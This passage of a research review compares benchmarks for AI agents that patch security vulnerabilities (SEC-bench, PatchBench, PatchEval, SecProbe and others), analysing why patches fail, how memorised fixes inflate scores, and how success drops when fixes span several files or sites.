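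The contest systems did worse than general agents with the same model. Buttercup and RoboDuck ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and solved 42.7% and 29.6% of tasks, against 59.2% for Codex. Atlantis, which used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, finished below all three leaders despite its larger budget. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to designs made for older models. One of Atlantis's agents, for example, can change only one function per patch. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup's search step failed to find the relevant code and the system produced no patch.

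Raising the spending limit for three agents from $5 to $25 per task helped only a little. Codex rose from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code reached 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 46.4%. Hardly any run hit the $25 limit, so the agents were finishing with patches they judged to be good.

Between them, the 11 agents solved 146 of the 213 tasks (69%), about ten percentage points more than the best agent alone. No agent solved the other 67.

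### How the rejected patches went wrong

The most common fault was guarding against the symptom instead of fixing the cause. Of the 81 Codex patches that blocked the PoC but failed another check, 41 added a bounds check, null check, early return or similar guard near the place the sanitizer had reported. The shares were similar for Claude Code (47 of 87) and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (39 of 72). In the chemistry toolkit RDKit, Codex enlarged an array just before the line that overflowed it, but with other inputs the same bad values reached different arrays further on.

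Some patches stopped every crash but left the program producing wrong results, because the agent had changed code downstream of the mistake. The library Assimp loads 3D models, which consist of many small faces. One of its loops failed to advance a counter when it skipped an invalid face, which led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This removed the overflow, but the loaded model now had a different layout and a different number of faces.

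Agents also deleted the code that crashed. Deletion can be the right fix, for example when a program releases the same memory twice and one release must be removed. It was the wrong fix in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic. Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts information from encrypted connections, which removed a feature that users need.

Agents mostly wrote checks that were too narrow. Less often, they added a check that was too broad and rejected valid inputs, as the defensive PHP patch did.

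The comparison of outputs caught many patches that passed every other check. Without it, the average solve rate would have been 8.1 points higher. For Codex, 18 patches failed only this comparison. The team read all 18 and found them all wrong.

### Security or behaviour: which is weaker

Al-Maamari seems to disagree with Shen and colleagues about whether models are worse at fixing flaws or preserving behaviour. Al-Maamari collected 319 patches, about five for each flaw. Only 24.8% were fully correct, and 51.4% failed both the security and functional tests. The patches averaged 0.251 for security and 0.832 for functionality, so Al-Maamari concludes that models preserve behaviour far better than they fix flaws. Shen and colleagues call preserving behaviour a major bottleneck, and their strongest agents did worse on semantics than on security.

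Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Al-Maamari's functionality score is the share of tests passed, so a patch that breaks one test in a thousand scores 0.999, which was also the median. The security score is all or nothing. PatchBench fails any patch that breaks a test. By that rule, 112 of Al-Maamari's patches (35%) preserved behaviour and 80 (25%) removed the flaw, which shrinks the gap between functionality and security from 58 points to 10.

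The models also worked under different conditions. Al-Maamari's model received the code and the category of flaw in a single prompt, with no tools. It never ran the PoC, so it couldn't tell whether its patch worked. The agents on PatchBench could rerun the PoC after every edit until it no longer triggered the flaw, but they had no comparable check for harmless inputs. PatchBench's test of behaviour was also stricter, because it compared outputs rather than relying on the project's tests alone.

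PatchBench's results fit this explanation. The four agents that blocked the fewest PoCs all did worse on security than on semantics, just as Al-Maamari's model did. A weak patch often changes very little, so it preserves most of the program's behaviour but leaves the flaw in place. Once an agent can stop the crash nearly every time, the behaviour its patches break becomes the larger problem. Al-Maamari's figures show the risk of pasting code into a chatbot and accepting its first answer, but they are a poor guide to agents that can test their work.

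### Limits of PatchBench

PatchBench needs a reference patch, which exists only after someone has fixed the flaw, so it can be used to grade agents on old flaws but not to check a patch for a new one. Developers with a new flaw could compare the patched program with the vulnerable one, as DeepDiff does, and look into the false alarms themselves.

PatchBench also accepted some wrong patches. When Shen and colleagues read the accepted patches, they found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis left the root cause partly unfixed. Excluding these would lower Codex's solve rate from 59% to about 55%. Twenty minutes of fuzzing can't reach every path through a large program, so a patch may fail on a path that was never tested.

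The solve rates don't show how often agents correctly fix memory errors in general, because the benchmark leaves out flaws whose fix is on the crash stack, where an agent is more likely to look. It also leaves out flaws that sanitizers can't detect, such as missing permission checks.

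## What repair benchmarks contain and how memorised fixes raise their scores

AgenticRepair, MemRepair, ContraFix and EviRepair all report scores on SEC-bench, and EviRepair also reports scores on PatchEval. Both benchmarks consist of past flaws with public fixes, which may have been in a model's training data. Few of these fixes change more than one file. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets of real flaws and found at least one serious weakness in most of them.

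### The benchmarks in use

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SEC-bench* largely with language models. They started from 38,201 entries in the OSV database, kept 4,836 with adequate documentation, and then kept the 898 of those that had a sanitizer report. For each flaw, one agent had to compile the vulnerable version, another had to find or write a working PoC, and a third had to extract the security fix from the developers' commits, or write a fix itself if no commit worked. 200 flaws passed all three steps. Two of the researchers then checked these by hand and deleted any fix that a developer had pasted into the bug report. The set has since grown to 300 with flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service.

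A repair agent on SEC-bench receives the bug report, the sanitizer's output, the code and a working proof of concept (PoC). Its patch succeeds if it applies, compiles and stops the PoC from triggering the sanitizer. The benchmark doesn't run the project's own tests.

PatchEval covers 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in Go, Python and JavaScript. Wei and colleagues could build a runnable environment for only 230 of them. The other 770 have no tests, so patches are graded by comparing them with the developers' fixes, either by text or by asking a language model whether the two are equivalent. On the runnable flaws, the language model agreed with the tests only 76% to 81% of the time. Nearly all published scores use these 230 flaws. The agent gets a description of the flaw and, in some settings, the vulnerable functions. Where tests exist, its patch has to pass a security test and unit tests.

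In 2025 the best agent repaired 53 of the 230 flaws (23.0%) when given the vulnerable functions and one attempt. Without those functions, the best result was 43 repairs. Scores rose sharply when Wei and colleagues let models see the results of the grading tests and try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro's repairs rose from 52 to 134 after ten rounds. EviRepair, which has to write its own tests, has since reached 89.1%.

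Meta released AutoPatchBench in 2025. Its 136 flaws come from ARVO, a collection of more than 5,000 reproducible C and C++ flaws that OSS-Fuzz found. Its grading is much stricter than SEC-bench's. A patch must compile, stop the PoC and survive ten more minutes of fuzzing. A debugger then compares the values of variables in the patched program with those in the developers' fixed version.

Meta tried the benchmark with a simple generator that rewrote one function from the crash stack and retried until the PoC no longer caused a crash. It produced such patches for about 60% of the flaws, but only 5% to 11% passed all the checks, and even that overstated how many were correct. Experts read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing and judged five correct. The comparison of variables had accepted those five, but also seven wrong ones. The scores are weak evidence of what current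 agents can do, because those agents can read the whole repository.

Two unrelated benchmarks are called CVE-Bench. Wang, Liu and Xiao's *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 509 CVEs in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP, taken from CVEfixes, an existing database of security fixes. The agent gets a description of the flaw in all three settings, plus the file in one and the file and function in another. Its patch must pass tests that the team wrote based on how an attacker would exploit the flaw. SWE-agent with GPT-4 fixed 14% of the flaws from the description alone and 21% when the function was also named.

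Lee and colleagues cite work that found only 51% of the labels in CVEfixes accurate. The results by language also don't match the stated number of flaws, because the repair counts and percentages together imply about 1,450.

The other CVE-Bench, built by one engineer and described in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (Gatti Pinheiro, 2026), contains 20 recent CVEs from 18 Python projects. Each agent sees the full advisory, a report of what an attacker can do, or only the file and function with a hint. It has 20 turns and no shell. Its patch must pass hidden security tests and the project's existing tests. Claude Sonnet wrote the security tests, and Gatti Pinheiro checked that they failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. Five of the security tests still rejected valid repairs, and correcting them raised each model's score by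 three to seven points.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 50% overall and 60% when it had the full advisory. In at least 16 of its 60 runs it never edited a file, often because it was still reading when it ran out of turns. An agent without that limit would probably score higher.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent gets | What counts as a fix | Leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench | 300 in C and C++ | Bug report, sanitizer report, code, PoC | Compiles and stops the PoC | 97.3% (Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol) |
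| PatchEval | 230 runnable, of 1,000, in Go, Python and JavaScript | Description and code, sometimes the functions | Passes security and unit tests | 89.1% (EviRepair, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) |
| AutoPatchBench | 136 in C and C++ | Crash stack and code | Stops the PoC, survives fuzzing, matches the developers' version | 5–11% (simple generator, 113 easier tasks) |
| CVE-Bench, 2025 | 509 in four languages | Description, sometimes file and function | Passes tests based on the attack | 21% (SWE-agent, GPT-4) |
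| CVE-Bench, 2026 | 20 in Python | Advisory, symptoms or location | Passes hidden security tests and existing tests | 50% (GPT-5.5) |

### How many fixes span several files

Wei and colleagues report that 120 of PatchEval's 230 reference patches have a single hunk and 110 (48%) have several. Only 28 patches (12%) change more than one file, and 7 (3%) change three or more. Because the team removed unrelated edits before counting, these figures are closer to what the fixes need than counts from raw commits would be.

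An agent that failed every multi-file task in PatchEval could still score 88%, about the same as the leading result. On the seven largest tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 14 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues report that the reference patches for SEC-bench's original 200 flaws change an average of 17.3 lines in 1.6 functions and 1.3 files, and the largest touches 11 files. At that average, at most about three in ten patches can involve more than one file, and the share is lower if several touch three or more. SWE-bench's patches for ordinary bugs are larger, averaging 32.8 lines and 1.7 files.

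Meta instead sorted AutoPatchBench by whether a flaw's root cause lies in one function. It does in 113 of the 136 flaws (83%), which form an easier subset called AutoPatchBench-Lite. The other 23 have causes in more than one place, which may or may not be in different files. Gatti Pinheiro excluded monorepos (repositories that hold several projects), fixes that also touch compiled languages and fixes that need major changes to a programming interface, and acknowledges that these exclusions favour compact patches.

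### Why runnable tasks tend to be small

A benchmark needs flaws that a researcher can reproduce on demand, which excludes many of the complicated ones. Wei and colleagues allowed two hours for each of 1,000 CVEs. For 442 of them, the developers or others had published a test that showed the flaw, and the team got 192 of these tests working (43%). For the other 558, the team had to write a proof of concept itself and managed only 38 (7%). Flaws that involve several components or services usually take longer to set up, so the team probably ran out of time on them more often.

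SEC-bench also includes a flaw only if agents built on 2025 models could compile the project, reproduce the failure and put together a working fix. They did this for 21 of 34 candidates from mruby, but for only 2 of 48 from PHP, whose code is far larger and more interconnected. Five projects supply 132 of the original 200 flaws. The sanitizer requirement also excludes authorisation errors, which may need the same check in several files.

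AutoPatchBench includes a vulnerability only if it has a valid crash stack and a fixed version that survives fuzzing without any new crash, which excludes flaws that have other bugs nearby in the same program.

Selection may not be the main reason benchmark patches are small, because many security fixes are small anyway. The median reference patch in CyberGym-E2E changed seven lines in one file. PatchEval's team prepared minimal patches for all 1,000 CVEs, so comparing those for the 230 runnable flaws with those for the other 770 would show whether larger fixes were more likely to drop out.

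### SEC-bench from 34% to 97%

When Lee and colleagues published SEC-bench in June 2025, the best agent fixed 34.0% of the flaws. That was still the top score on the benchmark's leaderboard in November, according to *VulnResolver* (2026), whose own system fixed about twice as many. Scores then rose quickly:

| System and model | Flaws | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 200 | 34.0 |
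| VulnResolver | 200 | 67.5 |
| AgenticRepair, GPT-5.2 | 300 | 73.3 |
| ContraFix, GPT-5-mini | 200 | 84.0 |
| EviRepair, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 300 | 96.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 300 | 97.3 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because some systems ran on the original 200 flaws and others on all 300, and Fu and colleagues also required the program to exit with a success code. Scores also vary by chance. When Lee and colleagues ran one agent five times on 80 of the flaws, it averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Chance could therefore explain gaps of a few points between systems, but not a rise of 63 points.

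Scores have risen partly because agents no longer make elementary mistakes. In the first tests, 62% of OpenHands's failures were patches in the wrong format, including one for GPAC that changed about 7,000 lines. SWE-agent's patches often didn't compile. Current agents edit the files directly and test their work, so they rarely fail in these ways.

SEC-bench also uses the PoC for grading, so an agent can test and edit its patch until it passes. Codex's score of 97.3% shows that it can almost always navigate an unfamiliar C project, change it without breaking the build and stop a known crash. The score doesn't show that the repairs are correct, and the same agent solved only 59.2% of the tasks under PatchBench's stricter checks.

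Team Atlanta found that the number of correct patches for the 63 contest flaws rose from 33 to about 45 by early 2026. This is better evidence of progress in correct repair, and the gain is much smaller than SEC-bench suggests over a similar period. But the flaws have been public since the contest, so newer models may have seen some of the answers here too.

### Measuring memorised patches

Shen and colleagues looked for memorised fixes in SEC-bench by measuring how closely each agent's patch resembled the developers'. Plain text comparison works badly for this. In the image library OpenEXR, for example, Codex added the same bounds check as the developers, in the same place and with the same return value. But it also added a comment, worded the error message differently and changed a loop limit, so a text comparison would rate the two patches as fairly different.

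Their measure, DiffBLEU, is a weighted sum of four scores between 0 and 1:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 *B* + 0.3 *W* + 0.2 *S* + 0.2 *D*

- *B* is the BLEU score, a measure of how many short sequences of symbols in the agent's changed lines also occur in the developers' changed lines.
- *W* is the same measure with more weight on keywords such as `if` and `return`.
- *S* is the share of the code structure around the agent's change that matches the structure around the developers' change.
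- *D* is the share of data-flow links that match, where a link connects the place a variable gets its value to a place that uses it.

Before computing *B* and *W*, the program removes comments and replaces text and numbers with placeholders. It also treats added and deleted lines as different symbols, so a patch that adds a line doesn't resemble one that deletes it.

Suppose a patch like the OpenEXR one scored 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.70 on the four terms. Its total would be 0.24 + 0.255 + 0.18 + 0.14 = 0.815. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if its total is above 0.75, so they would flag this one. If an agent changed the same function but fixed the flaw in its own way, its patch might score 0.20, 0.25, 0.90 and 0.80. The total would be 0.475, so the patch would not be flagged. The first two terms can contribute at most 0.6 and the last two at most 0.4, so neither similar wording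 nor the right location is enough on its own to reach 0.75.

Three security researchers labelled which of the model Kimi K2.6's patches for 100 ARVO flaws were substantially similar to the developers' patches, and the team used these labels to set the threshold. The team then tested it on another 100. The researchers judged every flagged patch to be similar, along with 1.1% of the unflagged ones, or one patch in roughly 90. Only about ten patches were flagged, which is too few to conclude that the measure never raises a false alarm.

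Shen and colleagues then ran three models on all 300 SEC-bench flaws, each in two ways. The bare model received the function that the developers had changed, along with related definitions, and wrote a patch without running anything. The agent received the whole repository, the sanitizer report, the PoC and the commands to test its work. The table shows the percentage of patches above 0.75:

| Model | Bare model | As an agent |
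|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex) | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Claude Code) | 10.7 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (OpenHands) | 13.0 | 24.3 |
| Average | 11 | 25 |

The agents' patches resembled the developers' more than twice as often as the bare models' did, even though the bare models already had the function to change identified. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent reads more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall a fix from its training data.

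### What similarity can't prove

A model can write a patch with a high similarity score without having seen the original. If a program lacks a bounds check, competent programmers will often add nearly the same line in the same place. Agents can also test their work, so more of their patches are correct, and correct patches may look more alike than wrong ones. Part of the rise from 11% to 25% could therefore reflect better repair. Shen and colleagues say they can't attribute any particular patch to training data, which the companies don't publish.

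DiffBLEU can also miss memorisation when a model remembers where a flaw was and what caused it but writes the fix with different code. The patch would count as original, although the model never had to find the cause.

Copied patches can't account for most of the rise in Codex's score from 34%. Its patches were above the threshold for 22.0% of the flaws. Even if all of those patches passed only because they were copied, Codex would still have fixed about 75% of the flaws. Remembering the causes of flaws might still account for some of the rise.

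### Flaws that a model hasn't seen

Researchers can test for memorisation by comparing how well a model fixes flaws from before and after its training data ends. Lee and colleagues tried this with 15 flaws from each period. GPT-4o fixed 33.3% of the older flaws and 40.0% of the newer ones, while Claude 3 Haiku fixed 20.0% and 13.3%. They found no significant difference (p = 0.27), but each gap amounts to one flaw, and with so few flaws the test could have detected only a very large effect. Wang and colleagues collected 50 Python CVEs published after GPT-4's training ended. The agent fixed a smaller share of these than of the older ones and took more steps. Memorisation could explain this, but the newer flaws may also have been harder.

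PatchBench takes another approach, moving old flaws into newer, rewritten code where the original patch no longer applies. On its tasks, the share of patches above 0.75 fell to 0.0% for Codex, 1.4% for Claude Code and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Codex solved about 126 of the PatchBench tasks, and none of those patches was similar enough to the reference to be flagged. If correct patches naturally had nearly the same text, at least a few should have been flagged, so this is reasonable evidence that many of the similar patches on SEC-bench came from memory. The comparison is imperfect, though, because PatchBench also selects flaws that are hard to locate. About 40% of the patches on PatchBench scored zero, which means that the agent had edited a completely different place from the reference patch.

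Moving a flaw doesn't protect a benchmark for long. PatchBench is public, so future models may train on it. Shen and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure with newly discovered flaws.

Testing only on newly disclosed flaws is a simpler way to limit memorisation, but it doesn't rule it out. Of Gatti Pinheiro's 20 CVEs, 16 became public after March 2026. However, developers often release a fix months before they disclose the flaw, so a model's training data may include the corrected code without identifying it as a security fix. The data is less likely to include the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix together.

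An agent with a shell can also look up a fix that its model never learned, by searching the project's version history or finding the solution on GitHub. Gatti Pinheiro left out the shell for this reason. If an agent had a shell and web access, its score may partly measure its skill at searching.

Writing new flaws, as the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did, avoids both problems at first but takes experts a long time. The artificial projects that Luo and colleagues built for SecProbe also have no public fix to recall, but experts judged 8 of the 100 patches that passed their tests incomplete. The experts read only patches that two model judges had rated very differently, so the real number could be higher.

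A company can also keep its tests private, as Vals AI does with *CyberBench* (2026). On 5 November 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led that benchmark with 80.36%, ahead of GPT-6 Sol with 77.98%. The score combines finding flaws with patching them. Because the tasks are proprietary, outsiders can't count how many fixes need changes in more than one file.

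## How success changes when a fix needs several sites or files

Repair systems succeed less often when a fix needs several edits. The size of the drop is hard to estimate because few benchmark vulnerabilities need edits in more than one file, and most published scores are not reported separately for them.

### What one missed site costs

Suppose a fix needs edits at four sites and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all four right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Getting only three right may leave the software as exposed as before.

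Real sites aren't independent, mainly because one diagnosis guides all the edits. An agent that has understood the root cause will probably handle most of the sites correctly, and one that has misunderstood it may get every site wrong. Suppose an agent finds the true cause 92% of the time and, once it has, gets each site right 98% of the time. Its success at any single site is still about 90%, but it now completes a four-site fix 85% of the time:

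| Sites | Complete fixes, independent sites | Complete fixes, shared diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 88% |
| 4 | 66% | 85% |
| 10 | 35% | 75% |

An agent that repairs 90% of sites can complete anywhere from 60% to 90% of fixes that need four sites. It completes 60% if it never misses more than one site in the same fix, and 90% if it always repairs either all four or none.

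Sites affect one another in other ways too. Compiler errors can lead an agent to callers it has missed, which makes the later edits easier than the first. Edits can also clash, as when an agent changes what a function returns and then patches a caller as if the return value were the same. Researchers therefore can't predict a system's score on multi-site flaws from its score on single-site flaws, and have to measure it.

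### Lines, hunks and files

Shi and colleagues compared EviRepair, which reviews its evidence before writing a patch, with Codex and OpenCode on PatchEval's 230 tasks. They sorted the tasks by the size of the developers' patch and averaged each system's results over three models. All the systems fixed fewer flaws as the developers' patches got larger.

EviRepair led or tied at every patch size when size was measured in changed lines. Its lead was widest for patches of 21 to 50 lines, where it fixed roughly 72% of the flaws and the other two systems about 56%. When size was measured in hunks, it led on all patches except those with exactly four, and its lead was largest on those with six or more. It was clearly ahead on patches to one or two files, but OpenCode did best on patches to three or more, and EviRepair fixed none of the flaws whose patches touch four or more files.

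Patch size and file count therefore seem to make repair difficult in different ways. A long patch inside one function takes careful writing, and EviRepair's description of the attack path and the behaviour to preserve probably helps with that. Two one-line edits in separate files take little writing, but the agent has to discover that the second file needs a change.

The evidence on files is thin, though. Only 7 of the 230 tasks have patches that touch three or more files, and Shi and colleagues call their estimates for this group unstable. Presumably even fewer touch four or more. If there are four such tasks, a system with a one-in-three chance of fixing each would still fail all four about one time in five. EviRepair tried each task with three models, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but models often fail the same tasks.

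A benchmark would need many more multi-file tasks to show whether success falls when a fix spans several files. Researchers need about 90 single-file and 90 multi-file tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 50% to 30% at the 5% significance level. With PatchEval's 28 multi-file tasks, they could reliably detect only a fall of nearly 30 points or more from EviRepair's average of 79%.

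On SEC-bench, 90 of AgenticRepair's 220 successful patches (41%) edited more than one file, but some of those flaws probably didn't need multi-file edits. At most about three in ten of the developers' fixes for the original 200 SEC-bench flaws touch several files, and in md4c AgenticRepair changed two files where the developers changed one. SEC-bench would also pass a patch that edited two files and missed a site in a third, as long as the PoC no longer worked. To measure success on multi-file fixes, researchers have to sort flaws by what their repair requires. The closest practical guide is the developers' patch with unrelated edits removed.

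### Repairing one hunk at a time

Most repair systems write a patch in one go, or let the model edit in whatever order it likes. Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi²Fixer*, describe a system that plans the order and repairs one hunk at a time. They began with Defects4J, a collection of 835 ordinary bugs in Java projects, nearly half of which need several hunks. In the developers' patches they noticed three patterns:

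- **Symmetric fixing.** Several places need much the same change, such as a null check for each of two objects. The PHP closure flaw is a case of this.
- **Stepwise fixing.** One edit has to exist before another can use it, such as a new helper function and the line that calls it.
- **Change propagation.** One edit forces matching edits elsewhere, such as a new list of parameters and all the calls to that function.

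Multi²Fixer first has an agent read the code and write a report on the cause. A coordinating agent then builds a graph of the hunks, with links that record how one depends on another and how confident the agent is in each dependency. It uses the graph to choose the next hunk. Three copies of the model, each with a different amount of randomness, suggest edits for that hunk, and the coordinator picks one. After the last hunk, the system compiles the complete patch, runs the tests and revises the patch up to three times for each kind of error.

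The coordinator scores each suggested edit *c* as

*S*(*c*) = *κ* + *s*_ctx + *s*_state + *s*_rel

where each term lies between 0 and 1. *κ* is the share of proposers that suggested much the same edit. The other terms are the coordinator's estimates of how well the edit fits the surrounding code and the report, the edits it has already accepted, and the hunks still to come. Suppose two proposers suggest edit A and one suggests edit B. If A scores 0.67 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.47 and B scores 0.33 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.93, the coordinator takes B, because B agrees better with the rest of the patch.

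The Multi²Fixer paper gives the example of CVE-2024-3571 in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. LangChain's file store turned a user-supplied name into a file path without checking that the path stayed inside the store's folder. The fix has three hunks. Multi²Fixer first repaired the hunk that works out the folder's full path, then the one that works out each requested file's path and checks that it lies inside the folder, and finally added the supporting code that both edits needed. Two competing systems wrote patches that failed the benchmark's security test, and a third produced no usable patch.

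To see what the planning contributed, Hu and colleagues tried other ways of writing the patch on 372 multi-hunk bugs from Defects4J. The table gives the number of correct fixes, which the team checked by hand:

| Method | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole patch at once | 52 | 73 | 54 |
| One hunk at a time, developers' order | 81 | 116 | 70 |
| One hunk at a time, shuffled order | 79 | 113 | 69 |
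| One hunk at a time, coordinator's order | 89 | 129 | 72 |

Working on one hunk at a time brought most of the gain. The order of the hunks mattered much less, since a random order did about as well as the developers' own. The whole-patch version may also have lacked the three proposers, in which case some of the gain came from having several edits to choose from.

The tests on security flaws ran Multi²Fixer with GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, to allow comparison with older systems. Multi²Fixer fixed 19 of the 35 single-hunk flaws (54%) in VUL4J, a set of Java vulnerabilities, but only 5 of the 44 multi-hunk flaws (11%). That gap is far too wide to be chance, although multi-hunk flaws may be harder for other reasons too. In this test, Multi²Fixer was given the faulty functions in advance. Without them, it still fixed 19 single-hunk flaws but only 3 multi-hunk ones.

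| Benchmark | Multi-hunk flaws | Fixed by Multi²Fixer | Fixed by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VUL4J | 44 | 5 | 1 |
| SEC-bench | 65 | 11 | 9 |
| PatchEval | 120 | 19 | 17 |

(Hu and colleagues count 120 multi-hunk tasks in PatchEval. The benchmark's own team counts 110.)

Multi²Fixer has only a small lead over its competitors on SEC-bench and PatchEval. It has no lead on flaws fixed since 2022, where it and an earlier system called PReMM each repaired ten. Only three of Multi²Fixer's successes on each of the two benchmarks were multi-file, and one competitor had four multi-file successes on SEC-bench.

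These rates are badly out of date. EviRepair with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fixed 205 of PatchEval's 230 flaws, as judged by the benchmark's tests. The benchmark team counts 120 flaws with a single hunk, so even if EviRepair fixed all of those, it also fixed at least 85 of the 110 with several hunks. That is at least 77%, compared with 16% for Multi²Fixer with GPT-3.5. The same calculation shows only that it fixed at least three multi-file flaws.

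A better model doesn't necessarily improve every kind of repair equally. On Defects4J, Multi²Fixer corrected more bugs with DeepSeek-V3.2 than with GPT-3.5 (339 versus 326), but fewer of them were multi-file bugs (20 versus 27). With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it corrected 420 bugs, including 38 multi-file bugs.

Planning also breaks down when a bug has many hunks. On 11 of 16 bugs with ten or more hunks, the coordinator kept returning to hunks it had already repaired until it ran out of steps. In 7 of 20 other failures the team read, the right edit for one hunk depended on decisions about several others, so the system could not have settled them one at a time in any order.

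### Six multi-file flaws in one image program

Cao and colleagues tested their repair system, KeaRepair, on 55 past flaws in ten C and C++ projects. They report that six of the flaws, all in the image-scaling program ImageWorsener, need coordinated changes in several files. KeaRepair fixed none of those six, but it fixed 46 of the other 49 (94%).

KeaRepair relies on a store of 5,480 past vulnerabilities and their patches. For each one, a model has written notes on the cause, the risky behaviour and the fix, with one set about how data moves through the code and another about which branches the program takes. For a new flaw, a diagnostic agent first examines the code with three analysis tools, which trace where a variable's value comes from, check whether the program can get from one statement to another, and show how the code uses a sensitive function. The agent must base its diagnosis on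 their output. KeaRepair then retrieves the four most relevant past cases and writes a patch, which it can revise up to five times if the patch fails to compile, stop the PoC or pass the project's tests.

This design suits flaws that lie within one function. Each stored case pairs a single vulnerable function with its corrected version, so the notes leave out what had to change in other files. Cao and colleagues think this can lead the agent to a patch that is valid in its own file but incomplete for the project. The tools that trace data and branches also work only within a single function, which probably makes it harder for the agent to detect that another file is involved.

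The other systems based on large language models, LoopRepair, APPatch, PatchAgent and San2Patch, failed on all six ImageWorsener flaws, although they each fixed between 27 and 39 of the 55 flaws overall. But Cao and colleagues report that two older tools, VulMaster and VulnFix, successfully patched one of the six, a division by zero (CVE-2017-7962). VulMaster rewrites one function at a time, and Cao and colleagues gave it the location of the developers' fix. Either the flaw can be repaired with a smaller change than the developers made, or an incomplete patch passed the checks.

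All six flaws also come from the same program, so something else about its code may have caused the systems to fail. The result counts as one strong observation rather than six. Similar failures in several other projects would be much better evidence that the number of files is the cause.

### How partial repairs arise

SecProbe's artificial projects come closer to a controlled test, because their makers can adjust how much there is to repair. Luo and colleagues planted several vulnerabilities in each project, 1,285 in total across 353 tasks. An agent passes a task only if it repairs every vulnerability in the project and the software still works.

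The team compared versions of the same task that shared a type of flaw and a type of software, and had GPT-5.6 Sol try each version five times. Raising the complexity of the vulnerabilities while keeping everything else fixed lowered the pass rate by 13.3 points. Making the repository larger and more intricate lowered it by 8.0 points, and making the tests more demanding lowered it by 10.0. The increase in vulnerability complexity included changes to the number of flaws, the number of attack paths for each and the number of broken variants that the tests must catch, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It also can't firmly rank the three kinds of complexity, because each estimate has a margin of three to four points.

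Partial progress was common. Under SecProbe's grading, the unrepaired projects scored 44.5 out of 100 on average. After the agents' repairs, the averages ranged from 50.9 to 76.4, but no agent completed more than 28.33% of the tasks. Kimi K3 had the highest average score, while GLM-5.3 completed the most tasks. A gap between average score and completion rate is expected when one missed flaw fails the whole task. If a task has three flaws and an agent's success on each is independent, a pass rate of 28% corresponds to repairing each flaw about 66% of the time.

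Luo and colleagues sorted 253 failed attempts by their main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired some affected functions or paths and left others open | 96 | 37.9% |
| Wrong cause, security mechanism or location | 58 | 22.9% |
| Missed a rule of the application, such as who may do what | 52 | 20.6% |
| Broke required behaviour | 24 | 9.5% |
| Other or unclear | 23 | 9.1% |

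In the largest group, the agent had often found the right kind of protection but applied it to only one of the operations that needed it. In other cases it strengthened the visible operation but left an unsafe decision in a helper function. The agents' own tests could miss these gaps because another check in the program sometimes rejected the test request for a different reason, making the repair look complete.

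SecProbe's results show how agents handle several flaws in one project, but only partly how they handle one flaw spread over several files. In 98% of its tasks, the flaws together affect several files, and the median task involves four. But only 436 of the individual flaws (34%) affect more than one file, and Luo and colleagues warn that the counts describe affected code rather than the smallest possible patch.

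Some evaluations make it impossible to repair certain vulnerabilities completely. In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models one vulnerable Java function at a time, without the surrounding files, build scripts or tests. They put each model's version of the function back into the project, compiled it and ran the tests. A model working this way can't repair a flaw that needs a change to the build file as well as the code. Failures on such flaws would reflect this restriction, which doesn't apply to agents that can edit the whole repository.

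### Access rules that apply in several places

Fixing an access-control flaw often requires adding the same rule in several places. A web application may let users read, change and delete a record through separate requests, and each request needs its own permission check. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, collected 46 such flaws from six applications, including the medical-records system OpenEMR and the file-sharing server Nextcloud.

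These flaws don't crash anything, so the team had to write their own tests. For an unauthorised read, they placed a unique marker in one user's protected data and checked whether another user could retrieve it. For an unauthorised change, they checked the database to see whether the change had been made. A successful patch had to pass these tests and a second set, which checked that users with permission could still do their work.

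Before looking at any patches, the team listed the operations or requests that shared each flaw's root cause. A patch had complete coverage if it added some protection, correct or not, to all of them. The table shows how often patches lacked complete coverage. It pools three runs per flaw and counts only patches that applied and, where necessary, compiled.

| System | Flaws repaired | Patches counted | Patches that missed a place |
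|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% | 133 | 9.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 132 | 3.0% |
| Eight models, one prompt | 37.7% | 602 | 11.1% |
| Same models, could correct patches that didn't apply | 51.2% | 928 | 16.6% |
| Same models, could also request any file | 66.0% | 940 | 5.6% |

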